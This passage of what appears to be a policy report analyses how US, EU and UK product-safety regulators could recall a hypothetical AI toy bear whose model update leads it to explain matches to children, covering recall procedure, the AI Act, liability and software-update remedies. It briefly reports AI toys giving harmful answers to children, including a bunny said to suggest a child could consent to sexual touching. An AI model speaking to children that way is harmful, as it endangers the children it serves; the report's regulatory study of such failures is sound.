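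A Fast Track recall could suit Bruno's maker well, since the company would never have to argue about whether a bear's speech can be a defect. Bruno's owners would get refunds, but the legal question would stay open, and the next toy company could still argue that the CPSC has no power over a model's output.

Whichever route they take, the company and the staff negotiate a **corrective action plan**, which covers the remedy, how the company will reach owners and what happens to unsold stock. A voluntary plan isn't legally binding, but the two sides can sign a consent agreement that is. They then publish a joint notice.

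When the Commission orders a recall, the notice normally has to include the model number, a photograph, the number of units, the hazard, any injuries, the remedy, and the dates of manufacture and sale. The Commission can add any other information it considers appropriate, so Bruno's notice could also give the dates when the unsafe AI model was running. A negotiated notice could include those dates too.

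Once a recall is public, nobody may sell the product, whether the CPSC ordered the recall or the company carried it out voluntarily in consultation with the agency. FoloToy's pause on Kumma doesn't appear to have involved the CPSC, so a shop with bears in stock could presumably have kept selling them. The ban is harder to apply if the remedy is a software update. A parent reselling a Bruno may not know whether it has the update, and the buyer can't tell by looking.

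The CPSC reportedly issued 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, covering about 26 million products. CPSC's *Recall List* shows 40 recalls between 29 October and 19 November 2026, all for physical hazards such as loose magnets, collapsing chairs or overheating batteries. The closest to Bruno is a children's all-terrain vehicle whose adjustable speed limiter allowed speeds above the maximum for the age group. The danger came from a setting, but the speed limit was in a written standard, so nobody had to argue about what counts as a defect.

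### What the CPSC can't tell parents

Parents may hear nothing while the maker and CPSC staff negotiate. Section 6(b)(5) of the Act bars the agency from publishing what a company has reported under section 15. The exceptions are a formal complaint against the product, a settlement, a published finding on public health or safety, and the company's consent. CPSC also says confidentiality generally prevents it from disclosing active investigations. The agency may therefore be investigating Bruno even if a parent finds nothing about it on the agency's website.

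Section 6(b)(1) covers information from other sources if the public could use it to identify the manufacturer. The CPSC has to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair, and normally has to give the manufacturer at least 15 days' notice before publishing it. The agency can shorten this period if it finds that public health and safety require it.

These limits have a sensible purpose, since a false warning from the government could ruin a small company. With magnets, the drawback is a delay of about two weeks. Bruno's maker, however, could use those two weeks to switch to a different model and then object that the draft warning is no longer accurate. The government could avoid this objection by writing the warning in the past tense. If Bruno explained matches to children between 1 February and 20 March, a later update can't make that untrue. The warning wouldn't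 tell parents how the bear behaves today, but they could still talk to their children about matches.

In 2023 Feldman published a statement titled "CPSC Proves Once Again that Section 6(b) is not a Gag Rule". The exceptions to section 6(b) partly support him, but consumer groups such as PIRG aren't bound by the section and can name a toy the day they finish testing it.

### When the company refuses

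When a company refuses to recall a product, the CPSC's quickest response is a public warning, which it can issue without the company's agreement. The difference between a recall and a warning matters to owners. For example, the CPSC said that two infant bouncers could collapse with a baby inside. Kidsview recalled its bouncer in November 2026. For the other, made by Flyboss, the CPSC issued a warning telling parents to stop using it and dispose of it, and parents who do so get no money back.

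Companies can challenge CPSC warnings in court. Law360's *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets* reports that a federal judge sent one back in September 2026 because the agency hadn't adequately explained its position or its refusal to retract the warning. Bruno's maker could ask for a retraction after every update, and the CPSC would need new tests each time to justify refusing.

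To get refunds from an unwilling company, the agency has to bring a case:

1. **Complaint.** The commissioners vote to issue an administrative complaint, a formal accusation that the product is a substantial product hazard.
2. **Hearing.** An administrative law judge, who hears cases within government agencies, takes evidence from both sides and issues an initial decision.
3. **Commission decision.** Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who make the final decision.
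4. **Judicial review.** A company that loses can ask a federal district court to overturn the order.

The third step looks unfair to many companies. Arnold & Porter's *Leachco Wins Round One* (2024) points out that the body that hears the appeal also voted for the complaint. Other US agencies work this way too. A company can still go to court afterwards, but by then it may have been paying lawyers for years.

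Under section 15(c), the Commission can order a company to stop distributing the product, tell other sellers to stop, publish a notice and write to every buyer it knows of. Under section 15(d), it can order a repair, a replacement or a refund. The company chose among these remedies until 2008, but the Commission now chooses, so Bruno's maker couldn't insist on an overnight software fix if the Commission preferred refunds.

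However, if an owner has had the product for a year or more when the notice comes out, the company can deduct a reasonable allowance for use from the refund. In a case that takes several years, this would affect nearly everyone who bought a Bruno before the complaint. An early public warning might help, because consumers who learn of the defect within the first year keep the right to a full refund.

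Once it has started a case, the CPSC can also ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction against distributing the product. The injunction lasts up to 30 days at a time, and the court can extend it. This would keep the 8,000 unsold bears off the shelves, but an update probably doesn't count as distribution, so the maker could keep updating the bears already in homes.

### How long compulsion takes

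The Amazon case concerned carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Other companies sold these products through Fulfilment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores and ships the goods. The main dispute was whether this made Amazon a distributor. Amazon (2025) argued in its lawsuit that the CPSC should have clarified the law or written a general rule, and that even the acting chairman had admitted the statute was "not perfectly clear" on the point.

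Leachco makes the Podster, a lounging pillow for infants. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Oklahoma baby products company vindicated after four year fight* dates the CPSC's investigation to 2018. The foundation, which represented Leachco, attributes the three infant deaths in the case to misuse by caregivers.

| | Amazon | Leachco |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaint** | 14 July 2021 | 10 February 2022, a month after a public warning |
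| **Judge's decision** | Amazon is a distributor and must act | 3 July 2024, after a hearing in August 2023: no defect proved |
| **Commission's decision** | 29 July 2024 on liability; 16 January 2025 on remedies | 16 March 2026: complaint dismissed |
| **Court** | Amazon sued in March 2025 and lost on 24 November 2026 | Leachco failed to get the proceedings halted |
| **Position in December 2026** | Order stands; Amazon is considering its options | Closed, with no ruling on whether the pillow is defective |

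The CPSC won the Amazon case, but it took more than five years, and Amazon could still appeal. The order covers more than 400,000 products. Its terms include a full refund for anyone who proves they destroyed or disposed of the product, and monthly progress reports for five years (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). Amazon told Morningstar that it had already carried out many of the remedies (*Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders*, 2026), though some families had presumably used faulty detectors for years by then.

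The Leachco case ended after four years without an official answer on whether the company's pillow is safe. The judge found that the CPSC had not proved that the pillow had a defect or that any defect created a substantial risk. The Commission then threw out both the judge's decision and its own complaint. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A federal agency prosecuted an Oklahoma baby product company for four years* quotes the Commission's statement that the dismissal was not "a determination on the merits".

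This suggests that a case against Bruno would be hard to win. The CPSC lost before the judge even though it could cite three deaths, and AI toys have no recorded injuries. Bruno's maker could also use the argument about caregivers, because the harm would depend on someone leaving matches within reach.

The Zen Magnets case took longer than either of these cases. The CPSC filed its complaint against the company in August 2012 and announced the mandatory recall in August 2021. But the magnets did not change in those nine years, so evidence from the start of the case still applied at the end.

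### The faster route through the courts

Section 12 of the Act lets the CPSC skip the administrative hearing and sue in federal court over an imminently hazardous product, meaning one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The court can order a recall, repair, replacement or refund, as well as notices to the public and to buyers, according to the U.S. Code's *Imminent hazards*. After suing, the Commission can also issue its own orders under section 15 without waiting for a hearing. If the court decides the hazard isn't imminent, the Commission must rescind any order it made under section 15(c).

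This would work for the robot mower that stopped detecting people, but it would be risky for Bruno. A judge would ask why the danger is imminent when no child has been burned, and the maker could change the model on the morning of the hearing and offer to demonstrate that the bear now behaves well.

### Who votes on the order?

The Commission has five seats and currently three members, all appointed under President Trump. Feldman is still acting chairman. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) reports that Karen Sessions took office on 19 August 2026 and Brien Lorenze on 8 September.

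Three members make a quorum, so the Commission can lawfully vote on a recall order. That quorum is slightly fragile because Feldman's term was due to expire in October 2026, although the Act lets a commissioner stay for up to a year while waiting for a successor. If he left earlier, the other two could continue for six months.

For most of the previous year, Feldman was the only commissioner. Before the other remaining commissioner resigned in August 2025, the two of them delegated many of the Commission's powers. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC a Commission of One and Priorities for the Year Ahead* (2025) describes the result as essentially "a single-administrator agency". Feldman dismissed the Leachco case alone. A company that received a recall order in that period could have argued that one person had no right to issue it.

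The return of a quorum matters particularly for AI products. Morrison Foerster explains that the Commission generally can't delegate its power to issue subpoenas, which compel companies to produce documents and witnesses. The agency would probably need a subpoena to get Bruno's change records, since a maker that refuses a recall is unlikely to volunteer them.

The new members may be more interested in such products than their predecessors were. At his confirmation hearing, Lorenze said that one of his three priorities was keeping up with the risks of new technologies and connected devices, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). That priority falls well short of a call for the CPSC to regulate what AI toys say.

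Commissioners also have less independence than they used to. Trump fired three Democratic members in May 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed the president's power to remove such officials. A judge closed the fired members' lawsuit on 30 November (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). Commissioners who start a long recall case could therefore be removed before it ends, and a company with allies in the White House has more reason to keep resisting a recall.

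### Bruno's maker refuses

The timeline below is for a maker that refuses a recall and contests it at every stage, including in court. It allows seven months from the first complaint to the Commission's vote, which is quick. The time from the vote to the final order matches the Leachco case, and the court stage takes as long as Amazon's did.

| Date | Step | How a new model version could make the evidence stale |
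|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The maker switches model suppliers | Tests of the old version no longer apply |
| 8 February | A parent's recording reaches the maker | The maker can change the bear before anyone else tests it |
| 24 February | Last day to report; the maker says nothing, so the parent tells the CPSC | |
| April | Staff test the bear and make a preliminary determination | Staff have to test again after any update |
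| June | The CPSC publishes a warning | An update during the 15-day notice period could make it inaccurate |
| September | The commissioners vote to issue a complaint | The complaint may describe a version that has already gone |
| March 2029 | Hearing | The supplier may have retired the 2027 model, so nobody can run it again |
| February 2030 | Judge's decision | The decision rests on tests at least eleven months old |
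| October 2031 | Commission's final order | The order may require the repair of a fault that no longer exists |
| August 2033 | Court judgment | The court normally relies on the agency's record, not on new tests |

A child who was four when Bruno explained matches would be ten by the end.

The CPSC could partly protect its case by subpoenaing the change records early, keeping recordings of every version it tests and retesting the bear just before the hearing. It could also make the changes part of the accusation. The statute includes "the pattern of defect" among the reasons a risk may be substantial. If three of Bruno's five model versions gave dangerous answers, the agency could argue that the pattern is the release of untested versions to children, and a sixth version that answered safely would be a weak defence.

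If only one version was bad and the bear has worked properly for four years, a recall is harder to justify. The Commission has to find that a remedy is in the public interest, and refunding everyone for a fault that lasted six weeks in 2027 may not be. The maker would still have ignored its duty to report the fault, but penalties are a better response to that than a recall.

### Who can be ordered to act?

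The Commission can order a manufacturer, a distributor or a retailer to carry out a recall. If Bruno's maker is in Shenzhen and has no office or money in the United States, an order against it may achieve very little. But importers count as manufacturers under the Act, so the Commission can instead order the American company that imported the bears to recall them. That company may be one person with a rented warehouse who can't afford the almost $3 million needed to refund 30,000 bears at $99 each.

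Under the Amazon judgment, the CPSC can order Amazon to notify and refund families who bought an AI toy that Amazon stored and shipped, because the judgment treats Amazon as a distributor of such products. Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024) quotes the Act's definition of a distributor, which covers anyone "to whom a consumer product is delivered or sold" for distribution in commerce, apart from manufacturers and retailers. The ruling less clearly applies if the seller posted the toy directly from China and Amazon only hosted the listing.

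The model supplier is the hardest company for the Commission to act against, because the Commission can target it only if its model counts as a component part. The Commission could still order the toy maker to repair Bruno, and the maker would then have to change its instructions, add a filter or find another supplier. The Commission could also subpoena the supplier's records. But it probably couldn't order the supplier to end Bruno's access to the model, although the supplier could do so in minutes.

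If the maker is foreign, the order would therefore fall on a company that can't repair the product. Amazon can refund and contact buyers, but it has no access to Bruno's server. Families who see the notice can send a photograph of the discarded bear and get their $99 back. In the other homes, Bruno will keep talking as long as someone in Shenzhen runs the server.

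## How EU and UK authorities withdraw and recall AI products

National authorities in the EU can order a recall without a vote by commissioners or a hearing before a judge, so Irish authorities could order one for Bruno if it is also on sale in Dublin. A company that objects has to challenge the order afterwards. The difficulty is working out which law to use, because toy law, general product safety law and the AI Act overlap.

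### What the general safety rules cover

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, requires companies to sell only safe products. It defines a **recall** as any measure aimed at the return of a product that consumers already have. Withdrawal has its usual meaning. An overnight change to Bruno's server would be only a corrective measure, not a recall, because it wouldn't be aimed at the product's return.

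The regulation handles software better than US law does. Anyone assessing a product's safety has to consider any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" it has, as well as "non-embedded items" that determine, change or complete the way it works. The second description fits a language model on a remote server quite well, although the model's supplier could object that it sells a service and that the regulation doesn't cover services. Neither phrase specifies a test or a pass mark for inspectors, but a company would struggle to argue that a safety assessment should cover only a toy's plush and chip.

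The European Union also addresses mental health in the recitals, where it cites the World Health Organization's broad definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. It adds that safety assessments should take account of the risk that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create duties of their own. Even so, these recitals treat mental health as part of product safety, whereas Feldman's position is that psychological harm lies outside the CPSC's authority.

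Only part of the regulation applies to toys, because they have their own EU law. The same is true of most AI products, since any device with wifi has to meet EU rules on radio equipment.

| Part of the regulation | Does it apply to Bruno? |
|---|---|
| General safety requirement and the factors for judging safety | Only for risks that more specific EU laws don't cover |
| Manufacturer's duty to correct a dangerous product | No, toy law has its own version |
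| Accident reports, marketplace duties, recall notices and remedies | Yes, unless a more specific law has a rule with the same aim |
| Safety Gate, the EU's alert system | Yes |
| Commission's power to restrict a whole category of products | No |

The general safety requirement covers dangerous speech and emotional harm if toy law doesn't, so Bruno's maker could hurt its own case by arguing that toy law doesn't cover what a toy says. It would do better to argue that legislators deliberately left mental health out of the binding toy rules, so there is no gap for the general requirement to fill. A court could accept that argument for emotional harm, but could hardly accept it when a child burns a hand after following the bear's advice.

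### From a complaint to an order

An authority's powers over toys come mainly from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Officials can buy a toy under a false identity, inspect premises and demand technical documents. They can also demand access to embedded software when they need it to check compliance. Bruno's model, instructions and filters all sit on a server, not in the toy, so to get the change records the authority would have to rely on its more general power to demand data about the product.

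If the bear is liable to endanger children in normal or foreseeable use, the authority has to act. It can require the maker to make the bear safe, stop selling it, recall it or warn owners. It can also require the maker to destroy the bear or otherwise make it inoperable. For a toy that depends on a server, making it inoperable could mean shutting the server down.

The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, or less in an urgent case. If an authority heard about the matches on 8 February 2027, finished its tests by 1 March and gave Bruno's maker ten working days, it could order a recall in mid-March. Real investigations usually take longer, but in the American timeline the Commission's final order came only in October 2031.

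The maker's best defence is an update. Authorities must act proportionately, and even for a serious risk the 2019 regulation calls for a withdrawal or recall only if nothing else would effectively remove the risk. If Bruno's maker changes the model during those ten days and the bear stops talking about matches, it will argue that a recall is no longer necessary. The authority could answer that an update isn't an effective remedy when the company can reverse it a week later. That argument is strongest if the maker refuses to hand over its change records.

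EU authorities should find it easier than US authorities to identify someone to receive the order, because a toy on the EU market needs a responsible company established in the EU. That company might be only an agent with a postal address, and, like Amazon, it probably can't edit Bruno's instructions.

When an authority orders an online marketplace to take down an offer of a dangerous product, the marketplace must comply within two working days. The order can also cover identical offers if automated tools can find them without the marketplace having to judge each one. Such an order would have helped with the plush bunny that returned to Amazon's British store under another seller within 48 hours. In a recall, the marketplace must write directly to everyone who bought the product through it, which the coalition asked Amazon and eBay to do voluntarily.

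### Accident reports and Safety Gate

A manufacturer that learns of an accident caused by its product has to report it without undue delay to the authority in the country where it happened. The duty covers deaths and serious effects on health and safety, temporary or permanent, including illnesses and chronic conditions. The maker of Bruno could dispute whether the bear "caused" a burn from matches that a parent left out. But the regulation also describes reportable events as occurrences "associated with the use of a product", which is much looser, so a careful company would report the burn.

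These reports go through Safety Gate. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU*, the system has one portal where the public can complain about products and another where businesses report dangerous products and accidents. National authorities also use it to alert each other. When an authority or a company acts against a product that presents a serious risk, the authority has four working days to submit a notification. The European Commission then has four more to check the notification and pass it on.

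A risk can be serious even if its effects aren't immediate, so harm that builds up over months of conversation could qualify. Someone would still have to assess how likely and how severe that harm is, and there is little evidence on AI toys. No EU authority appears to have ordered a recall because of what an AI toy said.

### What owners would receive

A company must directly contact every affected owner it can identify. This should be easy for Bruno's maker, because parents register the bear in an app. The company must also publish a notice headed "Product safety recall" that describes the danger and tells owners to stop using the product. It can't play down the risk in the notice by using words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by mentioning that nobody has reported an accident. A toy company that has announced only a "safety audit" would have to describe the danger much more openly.

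The remedy must be free, effective and timely. According to EdLaw's *Recalls, remedies and penalties*, the company must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. A refund must be at least the price the consumer paid, with no deduction for use.

Replacing Bruno would be pointless because a new bear would connect to the same server, which leaves a software repair or a $99 refund. Most families would probably take the money, or at least want the option. But the company can offer a single remedy if the others are impossible or would be disproportionately expensive, and Bruno's maker would surely argue that an update costs almost nothing, while refunding 30,000 bears would cost nearly $3 million. If that argument succeeds, owners get a repair they can't see, though they could still claim a refund if the company failed to complete it within a reasonable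 time.

### The Cayla doll and the Enox watch

European authorities have acted against children's products over non-physical dangers, but in the two best-known cases the problem was who could listen to or contact the child.

In February 2017, Germany's telecoms regulator, the Federal Network Agency, banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll. Anyone within about ten metres could connect to the doll by Bluetooth without a password and listen or talk to the child. The agency relied on German telecoms law, rather than toy law, because it prohibited listening devices disguised as everyday objects. The agency decided that a doll with a hidden microphone and an open radio link was such a device.

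This meant the agency didn't have to show that a stranger had ever spoken to a child, or estimate how often one might. But the ban covered possession as well as sale, so families who had bought a doll in good faith now owned an illegal device. The agency told parents to destroy the dolls and said it didn't plan to pursue the parents. The telecoms law didn't provide the remedies that come with a recall, so parents who wanted a refund had to rely on ordinary sales law.

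Germany still has this prohibition, now in a separate act on privacy in digital services. It might cover an AI toy that listens whenever it is switched on. It probably would not cover Bruno, which listens only when a child presses its paw, and the lesson about matches would not affect whether the prohibition applies.

The Enox case is closer to the problem of server-side changes. In early 2019, Iceland's consumer authority ordered the recall of the Safe-KID-One, a smartwatch from the German company Enox that let parents track and phone a child. The EU alert described unencrypted traffic between the watch's app and the company's server, and a server that gave out data without checking who requested it. A stranger could find a child's location, phone the child or make the watch dial a number they chose. Enox appealed and said the watch had passed German checks.

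The authority recalled the watch even though much of this fault lay on servers that Enox could change. This supports recalling Bruno, because a company couldn't easily claim that a product is sound merely because the defect is on its server. The precedent is limited, though, because the authority could rely on a breach of radio equipment rules, and anyone with the right skills could reproduce the fault on demand. A fault is harder to demonstrate in a bear that explains matches in three conversations out of ten.

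### The AI Act's definition of recall

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) defines a recall more broadly, as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A company could therefore recall an AI system without anyone sending it back. Switching off Bruno's server would on its face be a recall under the Act, but under the general safety rules it would be a corrective measure.

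The AI Act's definition of a recall covers systems "made available to deployers", and the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities from the meaning of "deployer". Read literally, this definition covers a hospital's AI system but not a toy in a family home. An authority would no doubt argue that legislators can't have meant to leave out consumer products, but it would be safer to order the recall under toy law.

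Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system that doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where relevant, deployers and importers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities. Bruno's maker would normally be the provider, since it sells the bear under its own name. Article 20 doesn't list parents among those the provider must inform, so disabling the bear without telling them might satisfy it. Any duty to notify parents would have to come from the general safety rules.

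Article 79 is the authority's counterpart and covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. An authority with good reason to think that a system presents such a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company gets no more than 15 working days, or less if a more specific law sets a shorter period.
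3. If the company does too little, the authority takes provisional measures itself, which can include a ban or a recall, and informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure stands and the other countries have to take similar action.

For products such as toys, authorities follow the procedure in toy law instead of this one if it offers equivalent protection. An inspector investigating Bruno may therefore never use Article 79 of the AI Act.

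The timing is another reason to prefer toy law. The "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. For AI built into products, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The position in December 2026 is uneven:

| AI Act rule | In force in December 2026? | What it means for Bruno |
|---|---|---|
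| Ban on exploiting a child's age to cause significant harm (Article 5) | Yes, since February 2025 | Applies, but is hard to prove |
| Duties on suppliers of general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | The supplier must give the toy maker technical information about the model |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | Yes, since August 2026 | Applies unless it is obvious |
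| Procedure for systems that present a risk (Article 79) | Yes, since August 2026 | Available in principle, with few rules to enforce |
| Duty to correct a high-risk system (Article 20) | No, from August 2028 for AI in products | Nothing yet |

Article 79 is in force, but the authority can take the steps above only after finding a breach of the Act, and most of the rules that Bruno might break don't apply yet. A separate article lets authorities act against high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act. It won't be much use for toys until the high-risk rules apply to them.

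The remaining ban is on exploiting children. When the Commission first presented it in 2021, its example was a doll with a voice assistant that encourages a child to engage in progressively more dangerous behaviour disguised as a game. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) described the Commission's examples as bordering on the fantastical. Talking toys have since made the doll example much less fantastical.

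Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's legal criticism has held up better. They pointed out that the draft ban applied only to systems that distorted behaviour on purpose, which few companies would admit to. The final text also covers systems that have that effect unintentionally. But they also pointed out that harm can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to count, and the final text still requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. This would make it very hard to apply the ban to a toy that makes a child slightly more dependent every evening.

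### When is an updated model a new system?

European law relies on an assessment before sale, which an update can make out of date. Under the AI Act, a **substantial modification** is a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

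The General Product Safety Regulation has a test much like the one in the new toy regulation. Under one of its recitals, a software update that substantially modifies a product should lead to a new risk assessment if it affects safety. This would fit Bruno's February switch, but the recital is guidance and doesn't give the maker a deadline or require an outside test.

The exception for planned changes is sensible because, without it, a company that fixed a spelling mistake in a prompt might have to pay for a new assessment. But a company could write "we may change language models from time to time" in its documents and call every later switch planned. An authority should require a plan to name the permitted changes and the tests each new version must pass.

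Ferrario treats this as a philosophical problem about identity and illustrates it with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, its provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is still the same system. Many doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

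Ferrario argues that an AI system remains the same over time as long as its function, its commitments about how it will work, and the degree to which it meets them stay the same. Ferrario concludes that the hospital system is probably no longer the same one, because the fairness rules changed its commitments and the retraining suggests that its performance had slipped.

Bruno's function is to chat with small children, and one of its commitments is not to teach them anything dangerous. The February switch leaves both unchanged on paper, but Bruno keeps the commitment less well afterward, so February's Bruno is a different system. This seems right, and it gives an authority a better test than counting changed lines of code. A one-word edit that disables a filter matters more than a complete rewrite that leaves the bear equally safe.

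Applied strictly, however, the test also treats an improved system as a new one. If the maker halves the rate of dangerous answers, Bruno's performance against what was promised has changed, so the improvement would trigger a new assessment. A company might then postpone a repair to avoid the assessment. The legal definition avoids some of this problem because it depends on whether a change affects compliance, and a regulator would be wise to treat deterioration and improvement differently.

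The other difficulty is measuring how often each version fails. If 300 conversations with each of two versions produced no failures, either version could still have a failure rate of up to 1%, and one could be far worse than the other without the test showing it. Ferrario recommends that companies describe a system's purpose precisely enough to test and report its performance in a standard, auditable form. "A friendly companion" is too vague to test, but a company could test whether a system "talks with children aged three to six and does not explain how to light fires".

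### Who pays for a bad update?

A recall refunds buyers but doesn't compensate people for injuries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs that compensation for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and also covers digital services that a product needs to work.

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Bruno's maker could have used this defence, since the bear was safe until February. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from an update, a connected service or a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

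The model supplier may also be liable. A connected service can count as a component, and the maker of a defective component is liable if the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use. This is much clearer than in the US, where it is unsettled whether Bruno's model is a component part.

The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. A child who develops an anxiety disorder could therefore claim compensation, but preferring the bear to other children would not be enough. The family still has to show that the bear caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its conversation logs, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

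A toy bear that entered the market in October 2026 generally remains under the 1985 rules, even if the same update in February 2027 makes it as dangerous as a bear sold in January under the new rules. The 1985 rules probably also cover most of the AI toys that children receive at Christmas 2026.

### British powers and the call to use them

After Brexit, Great Britain kept an older version of the EU's rules, the General Product Safety Regulations 2005. They define a safe product as one that presents no risk or only minimal, acceptable risks in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. A product that does not meet this definition counts as dangerous, whether or not it breaks a specific rule. The definition does not mention software, but a child asking a talking toy bear a question is surely foreseeable use.

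Trading standards officers and the Office for Product Safety and Standards can issue several types of notice under these regulations. A suspension notice stops a business supplying a product while the authority has it tested. A withdrawal notice stops supply permanently, and another notice can require a business to warn people who already own the product.

A recall notice requires a business to use reasonable endeavours to organise the product's return from consumers. The authority can serve one only if lesser measures wouldn't be enough and the company hasn't done enough itself. The authority normally has to give ten days' notice, but can skip this if the risk is serious and urgent. The company can insist that the authority take advice from an independent expert before serving the recall notice. As in the EU, an overnight software fix would give Bruno's maker a good argument that lesser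 measures were enough.

In November 2026, the government was investigating a plush bunny sold for children as young as three. Mortimer identifies it as the Luocute AI toy, which could also clone a parent's voice. Campaigners who tested it reported that it suggested a child could consent to sexual touching. A recording of that answer would be a reasonable basis for a suspension notice, but the notice would not protect families who already had the bunny.

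On 20 November, campaigners took a letter from 52 MPs and peers to Downing Street. Mortimer reported that the group, led by Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, asked the Business Secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe. The government said publicly that it was "urgently investigating" the bunny. In early December, J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children told Giella that the government had the power to act but had not yet used it.

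Wright is correct about individual toys, since an authority with good evidence that the bunny is unsafe could act today. But the letter asks for broader action than the 2005 regulations allow. Their notices require grounds for suspecting or believing that a particular product is unsafe, so an official can't use them to remove 28 different toys just because nobody has tested them. Removing the toys on that basis would probably require new regulations.

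The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gave ministers wide powers to make rules for AI toys but doesn't set any. The government has moved slowly since then. In July 2025 a minister said the Office for Product Safety and Standards was "actively exploring" AI in toys (Parallel Parliament, *Toys and Games*, 2025). That December another minister promised to review the toy regulations and consult before changing them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A call for evidence that covered AI toys closed on 6 October 2026 (Business Companion, *Government steps up action to protect children as AI-enabled toys emerge*).

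The wider reform is more promising. The UK Government's *The UK’s new product safety framework* (2026), a consultation that closed in June, proposes that safety assessments take account of risks from AI and machine learning. In *All change for the UK's product safety regime* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the reform to remove any doubt that the law covers connected products and software. The companion consultation, *The UK’s new core product regulation market surveillance and enforcement framework*, proposes civil fines so that authorities rely less on criminal prosecutions.

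The consultation's definition of "producer" is the part that matters most for Bruno. The category comes from the 2005 regulations, which already include others in the supply chain whose activities may affect a product's safety. The UK Government says the change in risk can come before or after the product first goes on sale, and it mentions digital modifications. Bruno's maker would plainly be a producer when it switched models in February. The model supplier might also become one if it replaced the model behind the bear with a less safe version. It would argue that it isn't in the supply chain for toys, but ministers could settle the point in a sentence when they write the regulations.

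Unlike in the rest of the UK, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation already applies in Northern Ireland. Business Wales' *Toys safety regulations* (2026) confirms that the new EU toy regulation will too, under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on the region's trade. From August 2030, a Bruno sold in Belfast will need a digital passport and a safety assessment that considers children's particular vulnerabilities. Whether one sold in Liverpool will need them depends on how the government responds to the evidence it collected in October.

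## Fixing the product by software update and checking the fix

Whichever authority acts against Bruno, the maker will probably offer a software update, which costs far less than refunds. A family that likes the bear may also prefer an update, if it works. Carmakers and a few appliance companies have used software updates to carry out recalls for years, but in some cases the dangerous behaviour continued after the update.

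### Choosing a remedy

Suppose that by March 2027 Bruno's maker accepts that the bear has been explaining matches since the February switch.

With a **patch**, the maker keeps the new model and adds an instruction or filter that blocks talk about lighting fires, so families keep a working toy. But the maker might block only the exact question in the complaint and miss a child who asks how Daddy lights the candles. A clumsy filter can also cause new problems, as one probably did in the toy that responded to a conversation about human reproduction with a self-harm warning.

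A **rollback** returns Bruno to the version that ran in January. Children used that version for months, so there is better evidence about its safety than there can be for any new patch. But the maker can go back only if it kept the old instructions and filters and the old supplier still offers the same version of the model. A maker that switches suppliers should keep the old account open until the new model passes its tests.

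The maker could also **switch off one feature**. Bruno would still sing and tell recorded stories but would stop answering questions. An inspector can check this in minutes, because Bruno can't explain matches if it can't hold a conversation. But families would lose the feature they paid for.

If the maker disables the whole toy, the hazard ends even if nobody understands the fault. Disabling a toy bear does little harm, but it is riskier to disable a product that people depend on. Samsung's recalled Galaxy Note 7 phones had batteries that could catch fire, so in December 2016 the company sent out an update that stopped the phones from charging. The American carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because some customers might have had no other phone to call for help.

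A **replacement** fixes a bad battery, but it helps with Bruno only if the family gets a different toy. A **refund** compensates the family even if the maker never finds out what went wrong. But parents may accept the refund and let their child keep the bear, so the maker should switch off the bear's conversation feature when it pays.

Combining these remedies makes sense. Bruno's maker could switch off the bear's conversation feature the same day and offer every family a refund. Once a repaired version has passed an independent test, the maker could restore the feature for families who kept the bear.

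### Smoke alarms and heat pumps

The Nest Protect was a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that owners could silence by waving an arm. Nest discovered in laboratory tests that the alarm could mistake other movement for a wave, according to IEEE Spectrum. A family rushing about during a fire might have silenced the alarm by accident. In April 2014 Nest stopped selling the product and used a remote update to switch off the gesture control. It expected a full repair to take two to three months, including approval by safety agencies in the US, Canada and the UK.

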